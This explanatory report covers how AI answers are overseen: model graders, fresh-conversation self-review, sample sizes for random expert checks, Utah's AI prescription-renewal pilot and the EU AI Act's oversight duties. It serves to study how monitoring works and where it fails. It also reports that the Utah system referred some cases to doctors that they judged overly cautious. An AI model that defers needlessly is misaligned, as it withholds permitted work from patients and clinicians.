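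Graders can recognise some bad inputs. When a retrieved document wrongly linked the Mexican president Felipe Calderón with Nicaragua, GPT-4o correctly traced the mistake to the document. But it had the reference answer, which a grader in ordinary use wouldn't have. The test also used only answers already known to have a problem, so it doesn't show how many bad answers a grader would find. Another model judged whether the explanations matched, and commercial models in that role agreed with a person on 85% to 90% of a small sample.

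A grader's scores are hard to interpret without expert marks to compare them with. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five models score medical answers for seven kinds of harm and took the middle score for each kind. The panel flagged 13.4% of the answers to one set of exam-style questions as critical. No doctor had marked the answers, so that figure can't be taken as the share that were dangerous.

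The five models also differed greatly in how harshly they graded. One scored social harm at about twice the panel's average, while another scored factual harm at 0.4 times the average. Taking the middle score limits the effect of one extreme grader, but it can't correct a mistake that most graders share. The instructions to the graders described scores of up to 0.5 as acceptable, but a middle score of 0.4 was enough to flag an answer. A few dozen expert marks would probably have exposed that mismatch.

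### Review in a fresh conversation

A model can also review its own work in a new conversation, where it receives the finished text but not the exchange that produced it. This is meant to make it less inclined to defend its earlier choices. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review the pieces in four ways. The main score is F1, which combines precision and recall as Ask-F1 does.

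| How the model reviewed the text | F1 | Missing content found |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation, text only | 28.6% | 19% |
| Same conversation, one review | 27.1% | 20% |
| New conversation, text and original request | 23.8% | 13% |
| Same conversation, second review | 21.7% | 14% |

The only clear difference was between a review in a new conversation and a second review in the old one. The new conversation's small lead over a single review in the old one could easily be due to chance.

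The paper's first version claimed that reviewing the text alone in a new conversation beat all three alternatives. Song later found that 92% of the error descriptions in one run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file. Because those descriptions might not have come from the model, Song excluded the run, and two of the three advantages were no longer statistically significant. The remaining comparison mixes the effect of a new conversation with that of language, because the model wrote its reviews in English in the new conversations and in Korean in the old ones.

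All four methods missed most of the planted errors, although the program that matched the model's comments to the errors may have undercounted how many the model found. Starting a new conversation takes little effort, so it is a reasonable way to run a second automated review. But that review can't replace an expert's check, and a reviewer that has only the finished text is even less likely to notice a missing input.

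### How many answers to check at random

If a share p of the unflagged answers are wrong, and an expert checks n of them at random and recognises every error, the chance that she finds no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and 300 checks, this is about 5%. So if she finds no errors in 300 checks, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks.

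But experts miss errors. If her catch rate is s, the chance of finding none is (1 − sp)ⁿ, and the upper limit on the error rate becomes roughly:

3 / (s × n)

| Catch rate | Upper limit after 300 checks with no errors found | Checks needed to bring the limit down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 300 |
| 80% | 1.3% | 375 |
| 60% | 1.7% | 500 |
| 33% | 3.0% | 900 |

A firm can estimate the catch rate by planting errors of the kind it worries about.

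In the triage example, 60 of the 9,000 unflagged answers are wrong and the experts catch 80% of errors, so 300 random checks would have a 20% chance of finding none. If they found none, the firm could conclude only that probably no more than about 110 of the unflagged answers are wrong, not that none are wrong.

If the expert finds one error in 300 checks, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%, assuming the expert misses nothing. Even after correcting that answer, the firm can't discard the result and keep drawing samples until one has no errors. It can fairly start a new count only after changing whatever caused the error.

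The limit also applies only to the sampled group as a whole. If one office produces 5% of the answers, about 15 of the 300 checks will come from that office. Finding no errors in 15 checks means only that the office's error rate is probably below 18%. An office that does unusual or risky work needs its own sample.

Random checks reveal little about very rare errors. To show that a disastrous mistake occurs in fewer than one answer in 10,000, a perfect reviewer would need to check about 30,000 answers and find no such mistake. This is another reason to send the riskiest answers to an expert every time. It also helps to mix the randomly chosen answers in with the flagged ones without labelling them, since experts may read an answer less carefully if they know the filter has passed it.

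### Turning a correction into a permanent input

Correcting one answer doesn't stop the model from making the same mistake again. To prevent that, the firm has to change what the model receives next time, or at least what somebody checks.

| What the expert found | What the firm adds | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The model didn't have the amendment | A reference file listing the signed amendments to each contract | The same wrong notice period in later answers |
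| Nobody had looked for an amendment | A required field for who last checked the records, and when | The same gap with other contracts |
| The answer didn't mention consulting staff | An instruction for every question about ending a contract | Notices that go out before the consultation |
| The model confused two clauses | A test case with the contract, the question and the right answer | The error returning unnoticed after a change of model |

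The required field works best if the software won't send the question to the model until someone has filled it in. People in a hurry may type "none" to get past the form. Asking for a name and a date makes this less tempting and gives a reviewer something to verify.

A missing input is worth testing with two cases. The model should answer "ninety days" when the amendment is in the folder, and ask whether anyone has amended the contract when it isn't. The firm can run both cases whenever it changes the model, the search software or the standing instructions. EvalGen similarly turned people's marks into checks, and users could run the chosen ones on answers they hadn't marked.

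Preventing an error also improves answers that no expert would have seen. Suppose missing amendments cause 60 of the firm's 200 monthly errors, and the filter flags only 20 of these because the model's answers sound confident. Experts who catch 80% of the flagged errors would correct 16. If the new reference file prevents 50 of the 60, it eliminates more than three times as many errors, and the experts can spend the time saved on other work.

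Permanent inputs can cause harm too. If an expert adds a wrong correction to a reference file, the error will affect every answer that relies on it, so a second person should approve each addition. Someone also needs to keep each file current, or it will eventually become inaccurate. Because models recall information less accurately as their input grows, the firm should remove instructions it no longer needs.

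Once the firm has fixed its most common errors, the remaining errors will be of different kinds. The filter may be worse at finding those, so the firm needs to check a fresh random sample of the answers it didn't flag.

### Withdrawing review in Utah

Utah is testing how to withdraw expert review in stages. In a state pilot that began in December 2025 or January 2026 (accounts differ), an AI system made by the start-up Doctronic renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the plan is for doctors to review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, after which the system handles that class by itself. The system will still pass uncertain cases to a doctor, as Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) also reports. The pilot covers 190 common medications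 and excludes pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injections, so it also triages by risk.

The state has published results from the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports as percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they work out as follows:

| What the AI did | What the doctor thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Renewal was appropriate | 655 |
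| Recommended renewal | More information was needed | 65 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | This was appropriate | 193 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | This was overly cautious | 87 |

The 65 requests in the second row are the most important for deciding whether to withdraw review. In each, the doctor wanted something the system hadn't obtained, such as a laboratory result. Renewal may still have been right, so the figure isn't an error rate. But if review had ended while the system performed at this level, about 65 in every 1,000 requests would have gone through without information that a doctor would have asked for.

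Inputs may also have been missing in some of the 655 cases where the doctor and the AI agreed. The doctors used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether renewal was appropriate. If a patient forgot to mention a new medicine, the doctor and the AI could both have recommended renewal for the same mistaken reason. Automation bias could also have raised the agreement rate.

Doctronic had told regulators that its system matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The company reviewed those cases itself, and they involved a different task from renewing prescriptions. The pilot's 91% agreement on recommended renewals is much better evidence about that task.

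If doctors found no errors in 250 reviews and had missed none, the state could be 95% confident that the error rate for that class of drugs was below 1.2%. If they caught only 60% of errors, the limit would be 2%. It is sensible to count each class separately, because a low overall error rate could hide one dangerous class. It would be safer to let the system work alone only when the upper limit on a class's error rate is low enough for those drugs, rather than after a fixed number of reviews, and to keep checking a random sample afterwards.

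In April, Utah's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended, arguing that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical assessment. The state's AI office replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation in the first phase, TechTarget reports. In July the board still wanted the pilot halted, according to Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026). Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't normally allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

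### The legal minimum in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing whether someone should get credit. A model that answers a manager's question about a canteen contract would not normally count as high-risk.

The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. How much oversight the law requires depends on the system's risks, autonomy and setting. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

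These duties don't apply yet because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to read every answer, and it sets no minimum catch rate. An organisation could therefore triage a high-risk system's answers, as long as people can still intervene effectively. The law doesn't require random checks of unflagged answers or tests with planted errors, but their results would be useful evidence that the oversight works.
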